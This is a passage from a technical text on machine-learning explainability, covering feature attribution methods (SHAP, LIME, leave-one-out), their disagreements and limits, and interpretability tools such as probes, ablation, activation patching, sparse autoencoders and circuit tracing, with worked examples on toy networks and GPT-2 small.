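Networks A and B illustrate the problem if the baseline is (−1, −1), outside the range on which they agree. Network A returns 0 at the baseline and 1 when either or both inputs are restored. Network B returns −2 at the baseline, 0 with one input restored and 1 with both. Occlusion gives each input 0 in Network A and 1 in Network B, while each input's Shapley value is 1/2 in Network A and 3/2 in Network B. The explanations differ even though the networks behave identically on every input of zero or more. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that unnatural perturbed inputs can mislead both methods.

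One remedy is to use only realistic replacements. The definition of SHAP values does this by averaging the output over the values that the missing parts could take, given the parts that are present. In practice, software often treats the parts as independent for simplicity, so it may combine one person's age with another person's job history.

But realistic replacements can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns x1. Its average output is 1/2 and its output at (1, 1) is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the inputs. With independent replacements, x1 gets all of it and x2 gets 0. With realistic replacements, each input gets 1/4, because knowing x2 reveals x1.

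An explanation based on realistic replacements reflects both the model and its data, while one based on independent replacements reflects only the model, including its behavior on inputs that never occur. Independent replacements are better for checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable, as long as the user also checks how the model behaves on realistic inputs.

### Disagreement between methods

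Data scientists often run several explainers on the same prediction and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said this happened often. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves could not be compared between methods.

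Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. They used several measures, including:

- Feature agreement, the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share.
- Rank agreement, the fraction that they share and also place in the same position.
- Rank correlation, which compares the order of all the features.

For a neural network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. A second network predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

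Agreement was much better between LIME and KernelSHAP on images divided into superpixels, where their rank correlation was 0.90. The gradient methods score single pixels, and the correlation between two of them, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), was 0.001.

Methods that measure different things can be expected to disagree somewhat. At (1, 1), the occlusion score of each input differs from its Shapley value, though neither is wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one case of a general method with three parts: a type of simple model, a way to perturb the input and a measure of error. Changing any part can change the scores. Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, because they ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or with far more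 samples than earlier work recommended.

This makes disagreement less alarming, but it doesn't tell a user which explanation to act on. A user should first decide what they want to know, then choose a method that measures it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explainers agree more. That would remove the confusion, but explainers that agree can still mislead the user about their question.

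### Scores and counterfactual behaviour

People often use feature attribution scores to predict what would happen if the input changed. For example, a loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would have helped. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such inferences can fail completely.

The 2022 preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* presents a theorem about attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if it scores a sum of models by adding up their separate scores. The theorem states that if the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet, inferring its behaviour from such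 scores can be no better than random guessing.

Three functions show how this happens. Each returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The last one uses h(t) = 2t − 3 ReLU(t − 0.5), which rises to 1 at t = 0.5 and then falls to 0.5 at t = 1.

| Function | Scores at (1, 1) from SHAP and integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | Change in output if x1 rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| min(x1 + x2, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
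| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | +0.05 |
| h(x1) + h(x2) | 1/2, 1/2 | −0.1 |

A user who sees only the scores can't tell whether raising x1 would increase the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Completeness fixes the total change in output between two distant points, but a rich class of models includes functions with the same total change that rise, fall or stay flat in x1 near the input.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that scores are uninformative for every model. If a user knows that the model is close to linear, the scores are a good guide to the effects of small changes in the input. But users of neural networks usually have no such guarantee, so even a correct and faithful attribution isn't enough to predict what would happen if the input changed.

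Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which they argue can outperform more complicated attribution methods. To find out what happens when x1 rises to 1.1, the user can run the model at (1.1, 1), and that one run is enough to distinguish the three functions in the table. Questions about a whole range of changes need many runs, but the outputs are directly relevant to the user's question. Querying requires only black-box access, so anyone who can run LIME can do it.

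### Language models and the cost of queries

Queries take much more computation with language models. A prompt may contain thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), and the model outputs text rather than a single score. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) cites the unlimited range of possible outputs and the computation needed to generate text token by token as obstacles to using LIME and SHAP.

A common solution is to keep the model's original response and measure how likely the model is to produce it from an altered prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this for leave-one-out attribution, the equivalent of occlusion for text. If Y is the response, C is the set of supplied passages and X is the rest of the prompt, the score of passage cᵢ is

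sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

One forward pass can score the whole stored response, so there is no need to generate a new one for each query. But scoring requires the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. RoPE-LIME gets them from an open-source model that stands in for the closed one. This is cheaper, but the accuracy of the scores depends on how closely the two models match.

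Leave-one-out also has the weakness that occlusion shows at (1, 1). If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may have no effect. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* then sorts passages by whether the response relied on them or on knowledge stored in the weights. It classifies a passage with a score of zero as mostly covered by stored knowledge. Two duplicate passages could both be classified this way even if the model would have failed with both removed.

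Shapley values can show that duplicated passages matter, but computing them takes many more forward passes. The table below gives the number of passes for a 20-sentence prompt and a 1,000-token prompt, assuming one pass per altered prompt.

| Method | 20 sentences | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 1,001 |
| Shapley values from 50 sampled orderings | 952 | 49,952 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰¹ |

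*TracLLM* (2025) notes that sampled Shapley values perform poorly with few orderings and require a great deal of computation with many, especially for long prompts. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports that there is no known well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text generation.

Scoring larger parts of the prompt is the simplest way to use fewer queries. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to whole sentences, about 15 to 24 per prompt. This keeps the regression manageable but can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

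Separate scores also miss interactions, where the effect of one part depends on another. For Networks A and B, the output under each mask is exactly z1 + z2 − z1z2, and no set of separate scores can represent the last term. Butler and colleagues use R² to measure how well an explanation predicts the outputs for masked inputs. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For these networks, it is 2/3 for the equally weighted fit, 1/3 for the Shapley scores, and 1 when the fit includes the interaction. With three inputs, as in min(x1 + x2 + x3, 1), the R² of the Shapley scores is about −0.9. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier finding of negative values for SHAP on real models. Shapley values can therefore be a poor basis for predicting the effect of removing several parts at once, though this doesn't make them wrong as shares of credit.

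ProxySPEX searches for interactions between parts of the input. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the most important combinations from the trees. This works because interactions among many parts tend to come with interactions among fewer of the same parts, a pattern that decision trees learn easily. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than those of a linear model that scores each part separately.

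SPEX, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five parts among 100. ProxySPEX needed roughly a tenth as many runs for equally faithful explanations, but it still needs many. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for an input of n parts. For a 256-word film review, that is between 4,096 and 16,384 runs to explain one prediction.

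Reducing computation further often requires access to the model's internals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one reusable model that uses attention to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, so it doesn't need to fit a new simple model for every example. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores at once. For a permitted error of ε, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

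That guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the effects of interactions among tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions become more complicated. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this and tested their method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The method gradually reduces the model's attention to each token and computes derivatives by working backwards through the graph. The scores still describe only how the output depends on the prompt, but someone with black-box access can't compute them this way.

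## Reading and changing tensors node by node

Someone with white-box access can read the tensor at a node, or overwrite it and run the rest of the graph. Summary statistics can reveal that training went wrong, and reading an activation can show what information it contains. A researcher normally has to change an activation to show that the output depends on it.

### Numerical checks

A tensor may hold millions of numbers, so developers usually start with summaries. The minimum and maximum show whether any values have become extremely large or turned into NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as 0/0. A histogram shows how the values are distributed, and a series of histograms shows how the distribution changes during training. If the histogram of a layer's weights stays the same for thousands of steps, the layer has probably stopped learning.

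One possible cause is a dead ReLU. If the input to a ReLU node is negative for every training example, its output and its slope are always 0. Training then stops changing the weights that feed this node. To find dead nodes, a developer can count how often each one outputs zero:

dead fraction = (examples on which the node outputs 0) / (all examples tested)

Nodes of other types can saturate. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.00005 at z = 10, so a sigmoid node with very large inputs barely learns.

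The results depend on which inputs are tested. In Network B, the only hidden node outputs 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A developer who tested only those inputs would find a dead fraction of 1 and might delete the node. But the node outputs 1 at (0, 0), and without it the network would return 1 for that input instead of 0.

Healthy statistics show only that training ran normally. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" could pass all of these checks because its arithmetic was correct.

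### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activation h for each one, and fits the weights w and constant b in

p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the predicted probability that the input has the property. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new examples, h contains the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

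Sawant and Krejčí point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that finding information in an activation doesn't explain how the model uses it. Network A shows that the model may not use it at all. Its three ReLUs output h1, h2 and h3, and a researcher might want to know whether exactly one of the network's inputs is 1.

| Input (x1, x2) | h1, h2, h3 | Probe: h1 + h2 − 2h3 | Network's output: h1 + h2 − h3 |
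|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe is right every time. But the network returns 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its output doesn't reflect the distinction the probe detects. In Network B, the hidden value is 0 for both inputs, so no probe could separate them.

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers change the activation and watch the output. In *MURANO*, a paper on software for such experiments, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated a study by Marks and Tegmark of how the language model LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. They averaged one layer's activations separately over true and false statements, then subtracted the false average from the true one. The result was a direction, a list of numbers that can be added to an activation. Adding it to the activations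 for false statements covered 88% of the original gap between the model's true and false scores, and subtracting it for true statements covered 98%. The original study reported 85% and 97%. The model's answers therefore depend on this direction, which probe accuracy alone could not show.

### The logit lens

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The logit lens applies that last step early. If xₗ is the total after layer l, then

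logitsₗ = W_U · Norm(xₗ)

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logits rank the possible next tokens at each layer, so a researcher can see roughly where in the model an answer first appears. Direct logit attribution applies the same calculation to one component's output to estimate how much that component adds to a particular logit.

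Both methods assume that earlier layers encode information in the same way as the last one. This assumption becomes less accurate further from the output, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). The paper says this biased earlier research, which found damage-compensating components only in late layers. Like a probe, the logit lens reads tensors without changing them, so it can't show whether a token affects the answer. A token can rank first halfway through the model and have no effect if later layers cancel it.

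### Ablation

To ablate a node, a researcher runs the model twice on the same input. The first run is normal. In the second, the researcher replaces the node's value h with a neutral value c, and every later node computes its output as usual. The effect of the ablation is

effect = y(x) − y(x; h := c)

where y(x) is the normal output for input x and the second term is the output with the replacement in place. In zero ablation, c is 0. In mean ablation, c is the node's average over a set of reference inputs.

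At (1, 1), ablating a hidden node in Network A can have a very different effect from removing an input:

| Change at (1, 1) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set h3 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Set x1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The input x1 feeds both h1 and h3. Setting x1 to 0 removes 1 from the output through h1, but it also lowers h3 from 1 to 0. The network subtracts h3, so this adds the 1 back and the output stays the same. Ablating h1 leaves h3 at 1, so the output falls by 1.

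Occlusion gives x1 a score of 0 at this input, and ablation gives h1 an effect of 1. These results are consistent because occlusion describes the network's response to a different input, while ablation describes one step of its calculation. A developer therefore can't use the ablation of h1 to tell whether the prediction needs x1, even though h1 is a copy of x1 here.

Ablation can also create combinations of values that never occur naturally. For example, no input gives the values 0, 1 and 1 in the second row. If h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, then x1 is at most 0 and x2 is 1, so h3 has to be 0. The same concern applies to explainers that alter the input, such as by masking photographs.

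The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. In Network B, the hidden value at (1, 1) is already 0, so zero ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation replaces it with 1/4, its average over the four inputs in the probe table, and lowers the output to 3/4.

Ahmad and colleagues put all such choices on one scale. They pair each input with a partner that differs in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If the node's value is a for the original and a′ for the partner, then replacing it with v is a dose of

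λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 keeps the original value, −1 swaps in the partner's value, and 0 gives the midpoint between them. Suppose a node outputs 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one. Zero ablation is then a dose of −4, which pushes the node far past its value for the false statement rather than just removing the difference between true and false. Mean ablation is safer on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found that for one component of the language model GPT-2 small, the mean fell outside the range between the two natural values in 40% of pairs.

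### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a node's value with one from a run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation at that component.
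3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component is probably important for recalling where a landmark is. In symbols, the researcher compares y(x_B) with y(x_B; h := h(x_A)), where x_A is the source of the activation and x_B is the input that receives it. The inserted value is always one the component produces for a real input, though it may not fit with the values around it.

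Patching can also show which path an effect takes. In Network A, inserting h1 from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) lowers the output to 0. Inserting both h1 and h3 leaves the output at 1, as does changing x1 itself. Path patching, a version for larger models, changes what one component sends to a chosen receiver while other components still get the original value.

### What the weights add

The activations of Networks A and B show that they work differently, but not that they ever give different outputs. The weights do show this. Subtracting one network's formula from the other's gives

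A − B = ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2)

Both terms are zero if neither input is negative, so the networks agree on all such inputs. If an input is negative, Network A's output is higher by the amount that the input falls below zero. This is why the two networks gave 0 and −1 at (−1, 0).

A user who can send negative inputs could discover this with a single query, but only if they thought to try one. Each query also covers only one input, while the formula covers all of them. This could matter a great deal if a model behaves well on every input its testers try but badly on some input they don't.

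The algebra is easy because the networks have only a few weights. Nobody can simplify a language model with billions of weights this way, so researchers mostly use weights to check what a single component does.

### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known application of these methods to a language model. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, a sentence may say that Mary and John went shopping and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

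GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, using path patching to find the heads that affected each step. They patched in activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was repeated. They found a circuit, a part of the graph that carries out the task, with three main stages:

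- Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, negative name movers because they lowered the logit of the right name.

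The whole circuit has 26 heads. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The model seemed to find the answer by ruling out the repeated name, which suggested a weakness. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

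Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated parts of this study in 2026. They replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output for a corrupted sentence. Patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference more than patching any other heads, and patching the two negative name movers raised it most. Results for the S-inhibition heads were less consistent. Patching their contribution to the name movers' queries, which control where a head attends, weakened the effect of heads 9.9 and 10.0 as expected but slightly strengthened that of head 9.6.

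Bayat Makou and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers together. The logit difference should have dropped sharply, but it rose from 3.484 to 3.520. They conclude that this result doesn't show that the heads are necessary for the answer.

### Whether backup heads explain the result

Wang and colleagues had already found something similar. When they ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They identified eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

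Bayat Makou and colleagues don't mention backup heads, but the difference between their two experiments fits this explanation. In the single-head patches, they held every other head at its original output, so no backup head could respond. An ordinary ablation lets later heads recompute their outputs, and most of the compensation happens in those heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. On the paper's sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a fall of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The total fall was therefore about three times as large without the backups' response.

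Even then, the model would have kept about two-thirds of its original logit difference, so the eight backups can't be the whole explanation. The negative name movers also contribute, because they lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the compensation by later heads to these two negative heads.

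Neither mechanism obviously explains why the logit difference went up, though it rose by only 1%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation varies a lot between prompts and sometimes overshoots. The ablation may instead have left some useful information in place, since Bayat Makou and colleagues don't specify which sentences they averaged over. Backup and negative heads are the most likely explanation for the small change, but nobody has confirmed this by freezing them in the same experiment.

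### Redundancy

A backup node can hide another node's importance. Suppose node h has value 1, a second node computes b = ReLU(x2 − h), and the output is h + b. If x2 is 1, then b is 0 and the output is 1. Ablating h raises b to 1, so the output doesn't change. Ablating b alone doesn't change the output either, but ablating both nodes lowers it to 0.

Single ablations would suggest that neither node matters. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart. Activation patching has a related problem. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that a component's measured effect also includes its interactions with other components. In the GPT-2 small circuit, this made some components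 look irrelevant and others too important.

One remedy is to ablate nodes in combination, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid searching through them all by starting from a set of heads that researchers already consider important. They measure the effect of ablating every other head twice, once with the important set in place and once without it, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disruption.

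Researchers also disagree about what backups do before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the coupling is always there, whereas the word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. In the small example, if x2 is 1, b equals 1 − h, so it grows steadily as h falls. If x2 is 0.5, b stays at 0 until h drops below 0.5, like a switch. A single ablation shows only the end point, where b is above 0 in both cases.

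To separate the two possibilities, they changed the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in small steps and measured how ten later heads responded. Seven responded nearly linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. In a similar experiment with true and false statements in four larger models, 68 of 81 components responded linearly. This is good evidence for a permanent coupling, at least on these tasks. It also fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. But both accounts imply that an ablation can make a component look less important than it is.

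### Nodes with several roles

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. If one neuron responds to both cats and car engines, ablating it disrupts the network's processing of both. A researcher who tests that neuron only on sentences about cats will probably call it a cat neuron.

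A label can also be too narrow. Researchers named head 10.7 a "negative name mover" after studying it on a task about names. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and found that when the model is about to repeat a word, the head lowers that word's logit. In "All's fair in love and war", it makes "love" less likely after "and". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

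Jonas and Kording (2017) warned about such labels in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor running three video games, including Donkey Kong. Disabling some transistors stopped one game but not the others. Calling the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a mistake, because each performs a simple operation that the game happens to need. Jonas and Kording could record and change everything in the processor, but such access does not by itself prevent this mistake.

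Researchers can respond that they don't rely on ablation alone. Wang and colleagues checked the name movers' attention and weights as well as their effect on the output, and all three pointed to copying. That is much stronger evidence than an ablation effect alone, though it still comes from sentences of one kind.

### Patches that work through an unused path

If single neurons have several meanings, researchers can study directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and sparse autoencoders are one way to find many of them at once. To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces only that part of the activation:

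patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. In their example, a network computes

f(x) = 0 × u1 + 2 × u2 + 1 × u3, where u1 = x, u2 = 0 and u3 = x

The output is always x, and it comes entirely from u3, because the network multiplies u1 by zero and u2 never varies. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes u1 and u2 equally. Patching along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

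The output is exactly what it would be if x had changed to 5, but the patch achieved this by using the difference in u1, which has no effect on the output, to move u2, which is normally idle. A researcher could easily conclude that the network stores x in u1 and u2.

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. They found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although it was in a layer with almost no role in the indirect-object circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does encode this information, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism.

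Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They make two main objections:

- The test for illusions can reject a real mechanism. It removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later calculations and checks whether the patch still works. In the example above, u3 alone is clearly the right direction, but after this step the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so u3 fails.
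- The evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. The patches in the suspect layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, while the model itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right.

The first objection shows that the test is unreliable, but it doesn't make the patch along u1 and u2 valid evidence of what the model uses. Setting both to zero leaves the output at x for every input, while setting u3 to zero makes it 0. A successful patch therefore shows that someone can control the model through a direction, but showing that the model itself uses that direction requires evidence from runs without the patch.

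### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour. At (1, 1), Network A returns 1, and it still returns 1 if every hidden node except h1, or every hidden node except h2, is set to 0. Testing only this input therefore can't distinguish between three circuits. Testing (1, 0) and (0, 1) as well rules out the two smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-2 small. They compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and several others. The simpler circuit scored better despite being less complete, because its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46.

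Wang and colleagues therefore required completeness. If a circuit includes everything that matters, removing any set of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally. The simpler circuit failed this test because the full model had backup heads that the circuit lacked. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same role. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They could not explain most of these sets.

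Testing more inputs and ablations narrows the choice of explanations, but may never leave just one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list every possible circuit. They found that many circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

How serious this is depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to fix a fault may need only one circuit that predicts what a change will do, and can check the prediction by making the change. Someone who claims to have found the algorithm a model uses has to rule out the alternatives, and so far researchers have been able to list them all only for very small networks.

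## Methods that link internal tensors to a prediction

Input scores leave the mechanism unknown, and a tensor on its own doesn't show what the prediction depended on. Several methods connect the two by splitting the model f at a chosen layer. The first part, h, turns the input into that layer's activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into the output:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Any method that scores the inputs of a function can then score the components of h(x), because they are the inputs of g. In Network A, h(x) consists of the hidden values h1, h2 and h3, and g adds the first two and subtracts the third. For the input (1, 1), with the hidden values at (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives them scores of 1, 1 and −1. These add up to the rise in output, as the input scores do. They also show that h3 lowers the output, which no score for x1 or x2 could show.

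In return, the user has to make three choices:

- **Layer.** The scores cover only the layer where the user splits the model. A split at the hidden values leaves out how x1 and x2 produced them.
- **Basis.** Different sets of numbers can describe the same activations. If u = h1 − h3 takes the place of h1, then g becomes u + h2 and the scores for u, h2 and h3 are 0, 1 and 0. All the credit now goes to h2, although the network is the same.
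- **Baseline.** Network B's hidden value is 0 at (1, 1). Its score is 0 if the baseline is zero, but 1 if the baseline is its value at (0, 0).

The hardest choice is often which basis to use, because single neurons in real models tend to have several roles. Concept activation vectors let the user supply a direction, while sparse autoencoders learn many directions from data.

### Concept activation vectors

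A concept activation vector represents a human concept as a direction in one layer's activations. To test whether an image classifier's "zebra" score is sensitive to stripes, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect images with stripes and a set of other images, and record the layer's activations for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction in which it finds more "stripes", scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
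3. For each zebra image, compute the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v. This is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a small step along v.
4. Report the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

The direction v is the main source of error. If most of the striped images also show grass, v may partly represent grass. Researchers can test whether the result beats chance by repeating the procedure with random images in place of the striped ones, but this doesn't show whether v represents stripes.

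Even a direction that separates the examples perfectly can mislead. For example, the probe h1 + h2 − 2h3 detects a property that Network A's output doesn't reflect. Its concept activation vector is v = (1, 1, −2)/√6. The gradient of g is (1, 1, −1), so S(x) = 4/√6, or about 1.63, for every input, and the test would give the strongest possible result. But the derivative describes a step along v, and from (1, 1) that step leads to hidden values that no input produces.

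### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation a as a few active features from a large dictionary. In a basic version,

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e) and â = W_d z + b_d

where z lists how active each feature is and â is the reconstruction. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training minimizes

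‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second penalizes activity so that few features are active at once. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could be 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second, with a total activity of 1.4, or the third direction alone, with an activity of 1. The penalty favours the third direction alone, so the dictionary can hold more features than the layer has neurons.

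The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the third feature's activity is 0.9 instead of 1, which leaves an error e = a − â of (0.06, 0.08). Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by using a threshold or limiting the number of active features, but they still leave an error.

To link features to a prediction, a researcher can multiply each feature's activity by the slope of g along that feature's direction. The error e can be scored the same way, as e · ∇g(a). If g is linear, the error in the example accounts for 10% of the activation's effect on the output, even though it is only 1% of the activation's squared length. A low reconstruction loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the features explain most of the prediction.

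An SAE also describes activations at one place and doesn't show how features in one layer produce features in the next. In a transformer, this often happens through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A transcoder imitates the MLP by predicting its output from its input, whereas an SAE can reconstruct the MLP's output from that same output.

*DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, using identical architectures and training set-ups for both. In all six places tested, the transcoders matched the SAEs or did modestly better at the same sparsity. Other comparisons rank them differently, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review.

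### Circuit tracing

With transcoders, researchers can graph how features affect one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method for doing this and apply it to an 18-layer model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A replacement model then uses these reconstructions instead of the real MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

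The replacement model matches the original on only half the prompts, which isn't close enough to explain a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues adapt it to each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The adapted model then gives exactly the original outputs for that prompt.

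The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection once everything nonlinear between them is frozen. The edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold. If features supply 2 of an input of 3 and error nodes supply 1, a third of that input has no explanation, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

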